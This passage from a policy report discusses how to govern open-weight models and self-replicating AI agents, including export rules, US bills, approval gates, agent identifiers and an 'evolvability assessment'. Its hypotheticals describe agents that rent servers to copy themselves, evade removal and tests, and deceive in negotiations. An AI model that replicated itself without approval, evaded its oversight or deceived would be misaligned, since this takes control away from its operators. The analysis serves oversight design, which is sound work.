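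Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

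This could make it harder for Chinese companies to train the next base model, but it has much less effect on models they have already published. Kimi K3 runs on about 24 processors, so 750 could run 31 instances, each of which could serve many agents.

China has proposed to control the weights themselves. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes them:

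| Test in the draft | Models it would cover |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | No released Chinese model so far; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| A "global leading" level | Any model in the world's top ten for performance, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other measures |

The draft exempts weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. The draft was open for public comment for a month, but a duty to register exports in advance took effect immediately. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, but not that it is doing so now.

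A licence requirement in the developer's own country can prevent publication because it applies before a model is released. If China refused licences for future Qwen models, the existing models and their roughly 150,000 derivatives would remain. Developers would continue to modify them, but the population would lose its main source of new base models.

### What a ban could cover

In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, November 2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on which act the law forbids.

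A ban on publishing is the easiest to enforce, because few companies can train a frontier model and the government knows who they are. An American ban would apply to Meta but not Alibaba. A ban on hosting could make Hugging Face and American cloud companies drop Chinese models, although mirrors abroad would still offer the files. Banks and hospitals would probably obey a ban on business use, since inspectors already check them. Ball's suggestion of vague guidance would work mainly on companies like these. Enforcing a ban on possession would require searching private computers.

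American courts might also object to a licensing requirement for releasing weights, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours requiring government permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless.

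Digital sovereignty here means a country's ability to run AI services without another government's permission. National Law Review reports that Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a base from Qwen, a Chinese model family. Neither an American nor a Chinese ban could remove the copy Singapore already has, but China could block the release of newer models and leave Singapore with an ageing base. Countries like Singapore may therefore care more about who will publish the next model than about whether the current one is legal in the United States.

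### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set national rules for the largest developers. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), companies training frontier models would have to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

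The bill had not become law by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. Her outline of 19 November would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original bill would have stopped them from adding duties in several areas. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

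As introduced, the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would therefore not cover the refund developer. Even if it applied to foreign companies, it would not cover any Chinese model released by late October.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

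This bill fits closed models much better than open ones. No developer can shut down a stranger's copy, so extending the duty to downloaded copies would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. A company that gives its model away might also earn too little from it to be covered. The bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, so the attack on Hugging Face, which started inside a test, might not count as one.

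Senators were working on a broader measure in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. For open-weight models, a power to block could matter more than a power to shut down, if the government uses it before the weights are published.

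### Approval before an agent copies itself

Rules can still limit what agents do with a model once it is public. Rana and Singh propose that no agent obtain cloud computing autonomously or deploy itself without supervision. They would also require sandboxes, independent logs of high-risk actions, and planned tests of whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

With such a gate, the cloud provider would hold the refund agent's order for a second server and message the shop owner through a channel that the agent can't use, telling her what the server would run, what it would cost and when it would expire. If she approved, the provider would issue a credential that starts one server and then stops working. The provider should run the gate because anyone can edit a setting in the scaffold, as the refund developer did with the payment limit.

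A gate also changes how a population can grow. In the earlier example, 100 instances that paid for their own copies doubled in about two weeks, although 5% disappeared each day. If people approve only k copies a day in total, the growth equation becomes

dN/dt = k − d·N

and the population settles at N = k/d. With two approvals a day and d = 0.05, it would shrink from 100 instances towards 40, however much money the agents earned. This limit disappears if the number of approvals rises with the population, for example because every new agent has an owner of its own who approves two more. It also disappears if owners choose "allow always".

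### Identifiers, credentials and removal

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to every service it uses and that can be traced to a responsible person. A payment company could use it to see that forty accounts belonged to copies of a single agent. The identifier would also let companies track the agent's owner across services, which many owners would dislike.

A plain label is easy to fake, so the agent would have to prove its identity with a secret key. But copying an agent's files can copy the key too. Storing the key in hardware it can't be copied from would help. So would credentials that expire within hours and that only the owner can renew, since an unauthorised copy would soon lose access.

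Parts of these measures already exist:

| Measure | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | OpenClaw and EvoMap ask for it before some actions | A duty to require it before an agent deploys itself or rents computing |
| Checks on who rents computing | The US chip rule, for large amounts and for ownership in certain countries | A check on whether an agent placed the order |
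| Agent identifiers | Account names, API keys, X's rules for automated accounts | One identifier that works across services |
| Revocable credentials | OAuth, a widely used standard for letting software act on an account, has a method for revoking access | Withdrawing one agent variant from every service at once |
| Removal from marketplaces | ClawHub's moderation rules; the EU's Digital Services Act, for reports of illegal content | A duty to remove dangerous agents that are otherwise legal, and to warn everyone who installed them |

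The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a gate. From December 2027, it will require makers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can oversee and stop those systems. That would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that pays refunds, because the requirement depends on what an agent is used for, not on how well it can rent servers.

### The evolvability assessment

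Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop, as well as how capable it is. They list five properties to assess. One of their reasons is Continual Harness, an experimental system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. The table applies the five properties to three invented systems:

| Property | Fixed chatbot | Company agent that updates itself | Marketplace agent that can rent servers |
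|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Staff start each instance | Staff start each instance | The agent can start copies |
| Heritable persistence | Same weights and prompt; no memory of conversations | Revised instructions and notes carry over | Each copy gets the whole package |
| Variation | None between releases | The agent rewrites its instructions | The agent edits itself and adds skills; developers fork it |
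| Selection pressure | Staff compare versions before a release | The agent keeps changes that raise customer ratings | Income, installs and escaping removal |
| Environmental access | Conversation only | The company's own databases and tools | Browser, payments and cloud accounts |

The chatbot needs ordinary safety tests but no controls on replication. The marketplace agent has all five properties, and the ban on autonomously acquiring cloud resources would remove the most worrying one.

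The company agent is harder to judge. A single agent that revises its instructions is learning, since there is no population. If the company runs 500 instances and regularly copies the best-rated one's instructions to the rest, it has a population under selection, even though staff start every instance. Customers who get refunds they don't deserve tend to give good ratings, so instructions that lead to such refunds could spread. The company can at least inspect the instructions before copying them, and restore last month's version.

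Rana and Singh don't explain how to combine the five answers. Adding up points would be misleading, because a system with no variation can't evolve however high it scores on the other four. Yet a missing property isn't always a safeguard, because people can supply it, as when they replicate a popular agent by forking it. The answers also describe a particular deployment, not the underlying model. If the chatbot's weights are open, someone can put them in a new scaffold and turn the system in the first column into the one in the third within an afternoon. The assessment would therefore need to be repeated whenever an agent gained a permission such as access to a cloud account.

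### Changing what the environment rewards

Regulators and marketplaces could also leave copying alone and change which variants benefit from it. The breeder's equation gives an idea of how strong the incentive would have to be. In the earlier invented example, selection for short answers reduced accuracy by 4.8 points per generation. Accuracy had a variance of 30² = 900, so holding it steady requires

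900·β_a = 4.8, or β_a ≈ 0.0053

An agent that is ten points more accurate would thus need about 5% more copies than an otherwise identical one. A marketplace might achieve that by ranking accurate agents slightly higher. Token use would then fall more slowly, by 7 per generation instead of 20, because the same incentive favours agents that write more.

Deception testing could work in a similar way, with a marketplace refusing to list agents that lie in trial negotiations. Suppose a deceptive variant leaves w times as many copies as an honest one, and the test catches a fraction q of deceptive variants in each generation. Deception becomes rarer only if

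w(1 − q) < 1

The test has to catch more than a third of deceptive agents if they spread 1.5 times as fast, and more than three quarters if they spread four times as fast. This calculation assumes that q stays the same, but only the variants that pass leave descendants. A fixed test could therefore catch a smaller share each time, as happened when Ofria's programs evolved to evade a test. The marketplace would have to keep its tests private and change them often.

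Rana and Singh consider deception testing necessary, but point out that deception matters more when deceptive variants can persist, recombine and spread across deployments. A marketplace test addresses this only if new versions must also pass it. Otherwise, a publisher could list an honest agent and make it deceptive in the next update.

### A private copy in another country

Suppose a company in a country with none of these rules downloaded Kimi K3 the day Moonshot published it. The company has removed the model's refusals, runs the model on its own 24 processors and sells agents that handle refunds to shops in Europe and America.

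| Measure | Effect on this copy |
|---|---|
| Staged release, capability thresholds, data filtering | Lasting, but only if Moonshot acted before publication |
| Export licences for weights | None, because the company already has the file |
| The US rule on rented computing | None, because the company rents nothing and is far below the threshold |
| FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | None on the company; neither would reach a copy on its own servers |
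| Removal from a hub | None on this copy, though new users would have to look elsewhere |
| Approval before replication | None on its own servers; some if the agent tries to rent others from a provider that requires approval |
| Identifiers and revocable credentials | Payment services and online shops can refuse the agent |
| Evolvability assessment | None unless a customer or marketplace demands it |
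| Deception tests and removal duties at marketplaces | The company loses those marketplaces if its agents fail, but can still sell directly |

Regulators have some influence over the company through its customers. A European shop needs a European payment account, and the payment service can require that the agent be identified and have a refund limit. The company might comply, or it might sell only to shops whose payment services don't require this.

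An agent that broke into computers instead of selling refunds would not need an account in the country it attacked. That country could only ask the host government for help, block the traffic and fix the weaknesses the agent was using. Its security staff might well want an open-weight model for the repairs, as Hugging Face's did in July.
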